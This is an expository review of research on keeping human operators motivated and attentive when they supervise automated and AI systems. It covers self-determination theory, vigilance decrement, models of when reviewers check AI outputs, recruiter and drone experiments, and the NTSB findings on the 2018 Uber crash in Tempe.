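# Keeping people motivated and engaged when they supervise automated and AI systems

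## Motivation, engagement and the job of supervising a machine

A person who supervises an automated or AI system watches, reviews or approves what it does and can step in when something goes wrong. Pilots and process-plant controllers have done this work for decades, and AI has since brought it into teaching, medicine and the courts. Engineers call anyone who does it an operator, whether they control a plant from a panel or review AI outputs. Motivation is what makes an operator start the task, put effort into it and keep going. The design of the job can raise or lower that motivation.

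Exam grading is a simple example. A tutor normally compares each answer with the sample solution and decides how many points it deserves, but when grading is automated, an AI awards the points and the tutor uses the same expertise to check them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of checking with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the grades that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given in two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers explained that university exam rules required a human check. Participants often went through every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the AI had awarded wrongly, settle borderline cases, or pick out answers that were easy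 and enjoyable to grade. A 20-minute session can only capture first reactions to work that people do for months.

### Kinds of supervisory work

One useful way to sort these jobs is by what happens if the operator does nothing, which is the main distinction Baum and Laux (2026) draw in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. In step-by-step approval, the machine waits, and the person is a "gate" because no output takes effect without them. In live monitoring, the machine carries on by default, and the person is a "switch" who can stop or redirect it. The two jobs can look nearly identical on a screen. An older scale of levels of automation measures how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does. It has neighbouring steps for a computer that acts once a human approves and a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind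 between those two steps.

The distinction also affects how a loss of motivation looks to others. An approver who has stopped thinking still has to click, which leaves a record that looks like diligence, whereas a monitor in the same state may leave no record at all, because the machine runs the same way whether or not anyone is paying attention.

In after-the-fact review, the operator checks outputs or logs once the system has produced them. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who did this for three months. The tutors read anonymised conversations between statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Students had already read any bad explanation by the time a tutor found it, so feedback could only improve the assistant's later behaviour. The tutors disliked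 not seeing whether it did.

The grader's job falls between these arrangements. The grades already exist, but a correction still helps the student if the results have not gone out. Baum and Laux would group this case with live monitoring, because their test is whether the person can still change the individual outcome. They also describe a role in which a person sets limits in advance and does no watching. A car's emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, but someone can adjust the distance at which it triggers. The same driver might also confirm each lane change and be free to override the route, and so hold several of these roles in one vehicle.

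### Bainbridge's ironies

These jobs all consist largely of the tasks that automation left over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined the consequences for industrial plants and flight decks. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and the operator gets an arbitrary collection of the rest. Automating the easy parts makes the hard parts harder, because the operator takes over when something is already wrong, with skills that have faded from disuse and without the running picture of the process that a person in control builds up. Manual controllers sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form that picture.

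Better automation makes the problem worse, because people get less practice when failures are rarer. Hiring less skilled people to monitor the system does not solve it either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later commentary, restates Bainbridge's argument that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or looking for.

Bainbridge also saw the effect on morale. She described the job as "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the skills that the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it.

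### Self-determination theory

Operators who take back work that a machine would do have some motive other than pay or orders. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, provides terms for such motives. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its own sake, out of interest or enjoyment. Extrinsic motivation covers every other reason for acting.

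The theory grew out of experiments in the early 1970s in which tangible rewards reduced people's intrinsic motivation while praise increased it. *Self-determination theory and work motivation* (Gagné and Deci, 2005) recounts that a meta-analysis of 128 laboratory experiments later confirmed both effects, but that the split between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation was hard to use in workplaces, where many activities are not interesting and most people need the money. Deci, Ryan and their collaborators therefore divided extrinsic motivation into four forms, according to how far a person has accepted the reason for acting as their own.

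External regulation depends on rewards and punishments that other people control. For example, a grader might check the AI's marks carefully because the department audits a sample, and become less careful when the audits stop. With introjected regulation, people pressure themselves through pride, guilt or shame. A plant operator might keep watching the panel because they would feel humiliated if they missed an alarm.

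Identified regulation means that a person accepts the value of a task, even if the task is dull. Gagné and Deci give the example of nurses who willingly do unpleasant work, such as bathing patients, because they care about the patients' comfort and health. Similarly, a radiologist supervising an AI might reread scans it has marked as clear because she does not want anyone to go home with a tumour it missed. In integrated regulation, this acceptance also fits with the person's other values and sense of identity. A safety driver in a self-driving car might regard protecting other road users as part of who they are, on and off shift.

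Ryan and Deci treat external and introjected regulation as controlled motivation. They class identified and integrated regulation, together with intrinsic motivation, as autonomous motivation, in which the person acts willingly. Autonomy in this sense does not require many options, so people whose jobs run on fixed procedures can still feel autonomous if they accept the reasons for those procedures. Amotivation, the absence of any intention to act, is separate from all these forms. It can set in when people feel unable to do a task, see no value in it, or see no connection between their actions and the results. A reviewer whose error reports get no reply is at risk of amotivation.

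People don't have to pass through these forms as stages, and most have several motives at once. The same grader may worry about the audit and also care that students get fair marks. Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, note that an analysis of questionnaires from 3,435 employees could not separate integrated regulation from identified regulation and intrinsic motivation. A job designer loses little by treating identified and integrated regulation as one target.

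What moves people from pressure towards acceptance, according to the theory, is the satisfaction of three basic needs:

- autonomy, a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions;
- competence, a sense of mastery and of being able to succeed and grow;
- relatedness, a sense of belonging and connection with other people.

Gagné and Deci argue that competence and relatedness lead people to take in the values around them, while autonomy determines whether they come to hold those values as their own or merely feel guilty when they fall short. Survey evidence supports this account less clearly. Hagger and Star (2026), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, combined 192 studies and found that only competence clearly predicted identified regulation, or motivation that comes from valuing the work, after accounting for the other two needs. The estimate for autonomy was positive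 but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If that pattern carries over to supervisory work, an operator who rarely finds out whether they caught a problem may struggle to believe in the task, however much freedom they have.

### Why accepted purpose is the practical target

Intrinsic motivation needs something interesting to do, and monitoring offers little, because operators should usually do nothing while the machine works properly. Ryan and Deci hold that people best satisfy the need for competence through well-matched challenges and positive feedback. Someone monitoring a machine gets almost no challenge for hours and then possibly far too much. Designers can't make the job more interesting by letting the machine fail more often because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would then stop trusting it.

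Enjoyment can also lead an operator to check the wrong things. The graders who chose answers that were pleasant to grade made their task more agreeable, but nothing suggests that the AI's mistakes were in those answers.

Identified regulation is a more realistic aim than intrinsic motivation. Operators don't need to enjoy monitoring the system, but they do need to understand what the monitoring is for and accept that purpose. This still requires a lot from the employer, who has to make sure the purpose is real. Operators who learn that nobody acts on their reviews have no good reason to keep believing that the reviews matter.

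Identified regulation seems to be at least as good for job performance as intrinsic motivation. Van den Broeck and colleagues pooled 124 samples of workers and found that identified regulation mattered more for performance, while intrinsic motivation mattered more for well-being and job satisfaction. In Hagger and Star's model, which estimates the contribution of each form of motivation with the others held constant, the standardised coefficient for job performance was 0.36 for identified regulation and 0.30 for intrinsic motivation. The margins of error overlap too heavily to conclude that identified regulation is better.

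These figures are correlations. In 157 of Hagger and Star's 192 studies, the researchers questioned people only once, and nearly all the outcomes were self-reported. The largest occupational groups were corporate employees, healthcare workers and teachers. Applying the result to someone who watches a control panel at night is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

### Engagement and its neighbours

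For an operator, engagement means active mental involvement in the supervisory task. Organisational psychologists use "work engagement" more broadly, to mean a person's involvement in their job as a whole. A devoted nurse could therefore score high on a work engagement questionnaire and still click through an AI's alerts without reading them.

Motivation does not guarantee attention. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People detect less the longer they monitor, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Some plants made operators write a log of instrument readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

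Workload can be high even when engagement is low, as when a reviewer races through a queue, but it can also be high because the operator is engaged. Bainbridge described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had the extra task of checking the computer. Telling them to try harder would have made their performance even worse.

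Job satisfaction is a judgement about the job, and a person may be content with a quiet shift that demands nothing of them. Hagger and Star measured it separately from work engagement. Intrinsic motivation predicted engagement more strongly than it predicted satisfaction (0.37 against 0.19), while identified regulation predicted satisfaction more strongly (0.77 against 0.57).

Bainbridge noted that operators do not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This can happen even to people who care a great deal about the outcome, because they trust the machine and believe that checking is unnecessary. They need evidence of where the system fails, whereas an operator who distrusts the system but cannot be bothered to check it needs a reason to care.

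### Four conditions for effective oversight

Motivation is therefore only part of what an operator needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out the whole list. They start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do so effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition.
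- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

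On their account, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so an effective operator is morally responsible and also has the right intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. The analysis is philosophical and gives no figure for how often each condition fails in practice.

The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An operator without real options may therefore come to feel like a bystander.

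Sterz and colleagues treat lack of motivation as a problem of fitting intentions, and a dull job that lets the mind drift as a problem of self-control. When a system has run without trouble for a long time, operators can slide into what psychologists call learned carelessness, which Sterz and colleagues say could be read as a failure of either condition. They also expect motivation to help with self-control and with the effort of staying informed, but they do not list it as a source of causal power.

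Some strong motives can make supervision worse. Some operators override a system's correct outputs to feel needed. A personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct an AI's unfair rankings may neglect the fairness check when it means interviewing people who look weaker on paper. Accountability can also discourage necessary overrides. If overriding the system means filing a report, an operator who expects trouble justifying the decision may let a bad output stand.

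## Judging how much motivation matters to performance

A more motivated operator would probably catch more failures, but the gain looks modest. Most of the evidence comes from schools, ordinary workplaces and laboratory tasks that last a few minutes, and little comes from people who supervise AI. An operator's reason to check also depends on how often the machine fails, so someone who checks one AI carefully may hardly check a more reliable one.

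### Intrinsic motivation and performance

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples, totalling 212,468 respondents, from school, work and physical settings. After correction for unreliable measurement, the correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both are normally distributed, a person more motivated than about 84% of others would perform, on average, at about the 60th percentile instead of the 50th.

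The link was stronger for the quality of work (0.35) than for its quantity (0.26). In a review job, quality would be the share of errors the operator catches, and quantity the number of outputs they review. Cerasoli and colleagues expected this difference because good work usually takes skill and personal investment, whereas assembling as many boxes as possible mostly takes persistence. That reasoning fits a doctor reviewing an AI's draft diagnosis better than someone watching a steady control panel, a task that demands accuracy but offers little to become absorbed in.

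Incentives predicted the quantity of work better than its quality, the opposite of intrinsic motivation. Cerasoli and colleagues put both into one regression, taking their figures for financial incentives from an earlier meta-analysis. For quality, intrinsic motivation had a coefficient of 0.35 and incentives had 0.06. For quantity, the coefficients were 0.24 and 0.33. A bonus for each output reviewed may therefore lead people to review more outputs without catching many more errors. Some rewards also harm intrinsic motivation.

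The correlation was higher at work (0.34) than in school (0.26), but it was also higher when someone judged performance (0.39) than when researchers measured it objectively (0.26). It is hard to say which figure applies to operators, but whether an operator caught a failure can be measured objectively, so 0.26 is the safer guide. Hagger and Star's newer estimate for intrinsic motivation is close to that.

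Cerasoli and colleagues also admit that motivation and performance may well influence each other. A reviewer who often finds errors has a more interesting job than one who never does, and may therefore enjoy it more.

### Experiments with incentives, feedback and goals

Experiments can separate cause from effect because researchers decide who gets an incentive. In tasks that demand sustained attention, an incentive may raise performance overall, or it may slow the vigilance decrement. The difference matters on a long watch, because an operator who starts at a higher level but declines just as fast will still perform worst near the end.

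Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, found that how money is put at stake affects which of these happens. Participants watched photographs that faded into one another about every 0.8 seconds. They pressed a button for each city scene and held back for mountain scenes, which made up a tenth of the photographs. Everyone began with $18 to lose. In one version, each wrong press on a mountain cost 25 cents. Participants did better overall than an unpaid group from an earlier study, but their accuracy still declined over the ten minutes.

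In the other version, the whole $18 depended on a single mountain with a green outline. Participants believed it could appear at any time, although it always came after ten minutes. Accuracy held steady until the mountain appeared in all three groups that did this version second, after a first ten-minute run. Accuracy declined in one of the two groups that did it first. Each group had only 17 or 18 people.

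Esterman and colleagues suggest that small running losses gradually reduce what is at stake, whereas the possibility of one large loss keeps the stakes constant to the end. An operator guarding against a rare disaster also faces constant stakes. But these participants could recognize the image that carried the large loss by its green outline, and real failures have no such marker.

Feedback can help even when no money is involved. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), students tried to spot a zero among similar characters that flashed up for 0.04 seconds. After each block of 90 characters, some students saw an accuracy score and others saw only a message that the block was over. In the first experiment, with 595 students and a nine-minute task, the feedback group did better overall and showed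 no decline between the first block and the last. This was partly because their performance jumped after they saw the first score. From the second block onwards both groups declined, but the feedback group declined about half as much.

An 18-minute version with 99 students gave a similar result, but a third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, showed no benefit. An unplanned analysis suggested that feedback mainly helps people with lower scores on reasoning tests, though the universities may also have differed in other ways.

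Students who reported more motivation detected targets better in all three experiments, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.43. But feedback did not raise their motivation. In the first two experiments, students rated their motivation only before the task began, which was too early to show most of any effect. In the third, they rated it before, during and after the task, but feedback did not improve performance in that experiment. Robison and colleagues think the scores are more likely to help people notice when their attention is slipping than to motivate them. If so, a feedback display could be useful even if it does not make operators more motivated.

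Specific goals also seem to help. *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* contrasts the instruction "do your best" with a target such as responding within 0.4 seconds with over 95% accuracy. Strayer, Robison and Unsworth (2023) found that specific, difficult goals reduced both lapses of attention and the decline over time. UT Arlington's *UTA study* (2021) describes earlier experiments led by Robison, in which goals were effective but feedback had a much stronger effect. A cash incentive for meeting a goal made no difference in those experiments, and nothing removed the decline entirely.

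All these tasks are much busier than most supervision. In the feedback experiments, one character in six was a target, while an operator might see a real failure once a month. If operators were scored after each hour of watching, there would usually be no failures to score them on.

### A simple model of the decision to check

Rare failures also weaken the reason to look for them. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that an operator checks an output when

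p × d × v + b > c

where

- p is the AI's error rate,
- d is the chance that checking finds an error if there is one,
- v is the value to the operator of finding it,
- b is the interest of the task itself,
- c is the effort of checking.

The values of v, c and b share the same arbitrary units. Let d be 0.8, v be 100, c be 3 and b be 0, so that the task has no interest of its own. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the expected benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. That exceeds the effort of 3, so the operator checks. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the benefit is only 0.8, so the operator doesn't check. The break-even point is an error rate of 3.75%.

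Over 1,000 outputs, the worse AI makes 50 errors and the operator finds 40, so 10 get through. The better AI makes 10 errors, and all of them get through because nobody checks. An AI with a 3% error rate would give the worst result of the three. Its error rate is also below the break-even point, so nobody would check and all 30 errors would get through.

At an error rate of 1%, it would take a large change to get the operator to start checking again. Perfect detection would not be enough, because it would raise the benefit only to 1. The value of finding an error would have to rise from 100 to more than 375, the effort of checking would have to fall below 0.8, or the interest of the task would have to exceed 2.2.

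Better AI weakens the incentive from bonuses for caught errors and from avoiding blame for missed ones, because p multiplies both. It even weakens the incentive from concern for the people affected, if the operator cares only about the errors they find. Interest in the task does not weaken, and neither does the satisfaction of a radiologist who regards careful reading as part of doing her job properly, because she gets it from every check, whether or not she finds a tumour. In the model, that satisfaction belongs in b. As the AI improves, operators have to rely more on motives of this kind.

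Skipping a check can be the right choice. If a missed error does 100 units of harm and a check takes 3 units of effort, checking every output at an error rate of 1% wastes effort. Skipping becomes a problem when a missed error harms other people far more than the operator. If it does the public 1,000 units of harm, each check is worth 8 units to them but still only 0.8 to the operator.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

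Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a similar model. A person can follow an AI's advice without effort, or make an effort and be certain of the right answer. They make the effort only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds the cost of that effort, which is the checking rule with d and v set to 1 and b set to 0. Decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because the person does all the work, and when it is flawless. Between these extremes, a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

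To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, the first 12 for practice. They judged who was good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua could score their answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew which. The recruiters earned an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

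The time recruiters spent on each application supports the model. Recruiters without AI took about 20 seconds. Those with the 75% AI took 9 or 10 seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI took about as long as those without AI. Recruiters also followed the 85% AI more often, in about 74% of cases compared with 53% for the 75% AI.

The accuracy results give much weaker support. Recruiters without AI made the right yes-or-no decision 72.3% of the time. The 75% AI improved this by about three percentage points and the 85% AI by about two, but the difference between the two AIs could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The finding that recruiters did better with the worse AI comes from a ten-point score that also took their confidence into account, and even that result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

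Recruiters with the almost perfect AI spent only about a second and a half less on each application than recruiters with no AI, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They opened about as many sections of each application, and they followed the AI's advice about 85% of the time. If only the expected number of errors mattered, they should have nearly stopped reading. They may have kept reading out of professional habit, because they doubted the AI's record, or because they were paid by the hour, but the experiment does not show which.

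Their extra effort did not always help. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters who used the 85% AI were right only about 74% of the time, so the AI would have done better alone. They must have overruled more good advice than bad. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer and were about as accurate as the AI would have been alone. The checking model leaves out this kind of harm because it includes the errors an operator finds but not the correct outputs they spoil.

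Collins also notes that recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the worse AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Either the wording or the percentages could have changed how people worked. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

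### Who has the final say

Effort may also depend on who makes the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a person and an AI who both try to find the best of several projects. The AI succeeds with probability E without effort. The person can raise their own chance of success by working harder, but each increase takes more effort than the last.

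If the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only when the AI fails. If the person has the final say, their work also lets them choose the project they prefer when the AI would have picked another. With the simplest cost function that Athey and colleagues use, the person's effort is 1 − E when the AI decides and 1 − βE when the person decides. Here E is the probability that the AI succeeds, and β is the share of their best possible payoff that the person gets from the AI's choice. If E is 0.8 and β is 0.5, effort is 0.2 when the AI decides and 0.6 when the person decides.

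In both cases, as in the checking model, effort falls as the AI improves. This can leave the organisation worse off even when it and the person want the same thing. Suppose the AI has the final say and the best project is worth 1. With a useless AI, the person makes full effort and the organisation gets 1. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the person's effort drops to half and the organisation gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

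Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best it could build. It might even choose one biased towards outcomes the person dislikes, so that they work harder to avoid its recommendations. This conclusion depends on a model that assumes people dislike effort and care only about results, which leaves out interest in the task and pride in doing it well. A deliberately worse AI would make more errors, and the recruiters' yes-or-no decisions provide no reliable evidence that people would compensate for them.

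A more practical lesson from the model is to give operators real authority. The drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* suggests the same lesson.

### What motivation cannot replace

Motivation does little to help an operator who cannot recognise errors. In the checking model, this operator's d is close to zero, so even a very large v gives them little reason to check. If they check anyway, out of duty, they will miss most errors.

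In the first feedback experiment by Robison and colleagues, ability, measured by reasoning tests, correlated with detection about as strongly as motivation did (0.25 and 0.24). Among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, the 75% AI improved the ten-point accuracy score by about 0.29 for those with considerable recruitment experience and by about 0.12 for the rest. But the experienced recruiters gained less than the rest from the almost perfect AI, which Dell'Acqua attributes to their habit of thinking for themselves.

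Missing information also limits how much motivation can improve performance. The recruiters saw only some of each applicant's qualifications and had to infer mathematical ability from them, and reading more carefully could not supply the rest. Similarly, a motivated supervisor cannot stop a system with a stop button that does not work.

A designer can check for these limits before trying to motivate operators. The designer can ask them to review a small set of outputs containing known errors, and give them plenty of time and a good reason to try. If they still miss the errors, they need training, better information or a different task. If they find the errors but cannot get them corrected, they need more authority.

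## Finding the causes of disengagement when little happens

Live monitoring is hardest when watches are long, events are rare and the automation seldom fails. Operators in such jobs may disengage because they are bored, overloaded or tired, or because they trust the machine too much. These causes look alike from the outside because in each case the operator responds late or misses the event. A designer who treats the wrong cause can make things worse, for example by giving an overloaded operator extra tasks that might have helped a bored one.

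### From a quiet watch to a late response

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, in which people watched a hand move round a blank clock face in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) notes that later studies usually find a similar curve for groups, but that it rarely fits individuals well. A designer therefore can't assume that every operator will stay alert for the same length of time.

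An operator who has to take over from a machine must do more than spot a signal. Operators have difficulty noticing and handling a failure after automation has been doing the work, which engineers call the "out-of-the-loop problem". In one influential analysis, the problem is a loss of awareness at one or more of three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

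Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review research that suggests how a quiet watch can damage all three:

1. With few events, the operator has nothing satisfying to do and becomes bored.
2. Their thoughts drift to unrelated matters, which psychologists call mind wandering.
3. They take in less from the display, so their picture of the system goes out of date.
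4. With a poor picture, they find the display less meaningful, and their mind wanders further.
5. When the automation fails, they notice late, or they misread the situation and do the wrong thing.

The evidence for individual causal steps is stronger than the evidence for the full sequence. In one simulator study, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. They thought about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. In another study, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether overreliance on automation frees attention for other thoughts or whether mind wandering comes first.

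Operators can also lose track of a system without being bored. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet. Its crew were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

Boredom doesn't always ruin performance. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted almost half of the time. The best performer mostly kept at least some attention on the task. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% lower, because he checked on the vehicles periodically and helped the automation when it needed him. Four of the top five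 performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Checking periodically works only when the system can wait for the operator, which a car in traffic usually can't do.

### Mind wandering and reliable automation

In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested the plausible idea that people's minds wander more when they supervise a more reliable machine. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles, and they intervened when it was heading for a collision. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 encounters on one day and in only 5 on another. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been.

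Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten, when only about a fifth of reports described full attention to the task. Most of the remaining reports in those last ten minutes described thoughts loosely related to the task, such as how well the participant was doing.

Participants trusted the more reliable autopilot more (3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the less reliable one), but the researchers found no difference in how often their minds wandered to unrelated things. With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Even the better autopilot failed about once every ten minutes, and the participants were novices who had no time to get used to a machine that almost never fails. Still, the result suggests that trust and mind wandering can vary separately. If so, teaching operators to trust a system less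 may not stop their minds from wandering.

Gouraud and colleagues suggested but did not test an explanation based on self-determination theory. People feel less in control when a machine acts for them, and a deliberately boring task gives them little reason to adopt its goal as their own. They may then turn their attention to things they care about more.

### What each explanation predicts about a redesign

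Psychologists disagree about why detection declines during a watch, and their explanations lead to different redesigns.

According to overload theories, attention is a limited supply that hard monitoring uses up faster than the person can replace it. If these theories are right, designers should make signals easier to see, remove side tasks and provide rest. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which detection declined more when the task was more demanding, and a finding that lack of sleep worsens the decline.

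According to underload theories, operators disengage because the work is monotonous. They get bored, perform the task mindlessly and start thinking about other things. Their performance should then decline more if the job is made easier, and less if it is made more varied or absorbing. Some evidence supports this too. People have done worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and better when researchers made a task more engaging. Early versions of the theory attributed the decline to low arousal, but that could not explain why people find monitoring tiring and stressful, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Versions that focus on mind wandering answer this objection better.

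In the opportunity-cost model, people's mental capacity stays constant. As they work, they weigh the benefit of continuing against the value of what they could be doing instead, often without being aware of it. In the checking model from the previous section, the cost of a check would rise during the watch, so an operator who checked at first might later stop even though the AI's error rate had not changed.

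On this account, designers should make watching more worthwhile or the alternatives less tempting. Banning phones removes one alternative, but operators can still daydream. If the account is right, operators should also recover as soon as the stakes rise, even without a rest. The experiment in which people stood to lose $18 on a single image fits this prediction, since accuracy held steady in most groups. But Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch have improved performance only briefly.

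The overload and underload explanations could both be right, with the best performance at a load somewhere in between. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, detection declined under both low and high mental load but not under intermediate load. Researchers have not always replicated that result, and a designer cannot learn from a laboratory study what load is intermediate for a particular control room. A short trial that gives operators an additional, relevant task can help. If they catch more planted test items with the added task, they probably had too little to do before. If they catch fewer, they already had enough.

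When operators detect fewer failures, they may have become worse at telling failures from normal behaviour, or they may only have become more reluctant to raise an alarm. Suppose an operator catches 80% of failures early in a watch and raises false alarms on 10% of normal readings. Later, they catch 60% and raise false alarms on 3%. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate after converting each to a position on a normal curve. It is about 2.1 in both periods, so the operator can tell failures from normal readings as well as before but wants stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, d′ would have fallen to about 1.5, which would indicate a loss of sensitivity.

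Some researchers attribute much of the vigilance decrement to changes in operators' willingness to respond, which motivation and effort can influence. A brighter display would do little to help an operator who sees the problem but hesitates to report it. That operator may need clearer rules about when to intervene, or less trouble after raising a false alarm.

### Disengagement as a normal response to a bad task

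All these theories look for the cause inside the operator, but Hancock (2013) argues in *In Search of Vigilance* that the task is at fault. People forced to monitor under poor conditions reduce their effort to match, which he considers an appropriate adaptation. He calls the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment, because someone else imposes the monitoring. He concludes that designers should improve displays and remove the need for enforced monitoring instead of blaming operators.

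There are two main replies. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that laboratory tasks can be artificial but point out that detection also declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in military monitoring. The second reply concerns the remedy. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrast Hancock's view with that of the psychologist Joel Warm and his collaborators, who held that automation makes a decrement more likely however good the display is, because it turns the operator from an active controller into a monitor.

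Neither reply defeats Hancock's main point, because a decrement that occurs in real jobs can still result from the design of those jobs. If Warm is right, though, a better display will not be enough, and the designer will have to change what the operator does.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to consider the operator, the system and the employer separately.

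The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, for up to 26.5 seconds at a time. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at that time.

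The driver could still respond to a prompt. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The streaming began a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not gradually run out. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She had had time for seven hours of sleep and had been driving for about 45 minutes.

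The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. But video of her eyes cannot show whether she trusted the car too much or was bored. Someone might start a show before setting off because they expect to be bored, rather than because they trust the car too much.

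The automated system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path correctly. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

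Uber's engineers had programmed the system to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to act. Even after that second, it would not brake hard if braking could only soften the crash. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Safety therefore depended on the operator watching constantly without any prompt.

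Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

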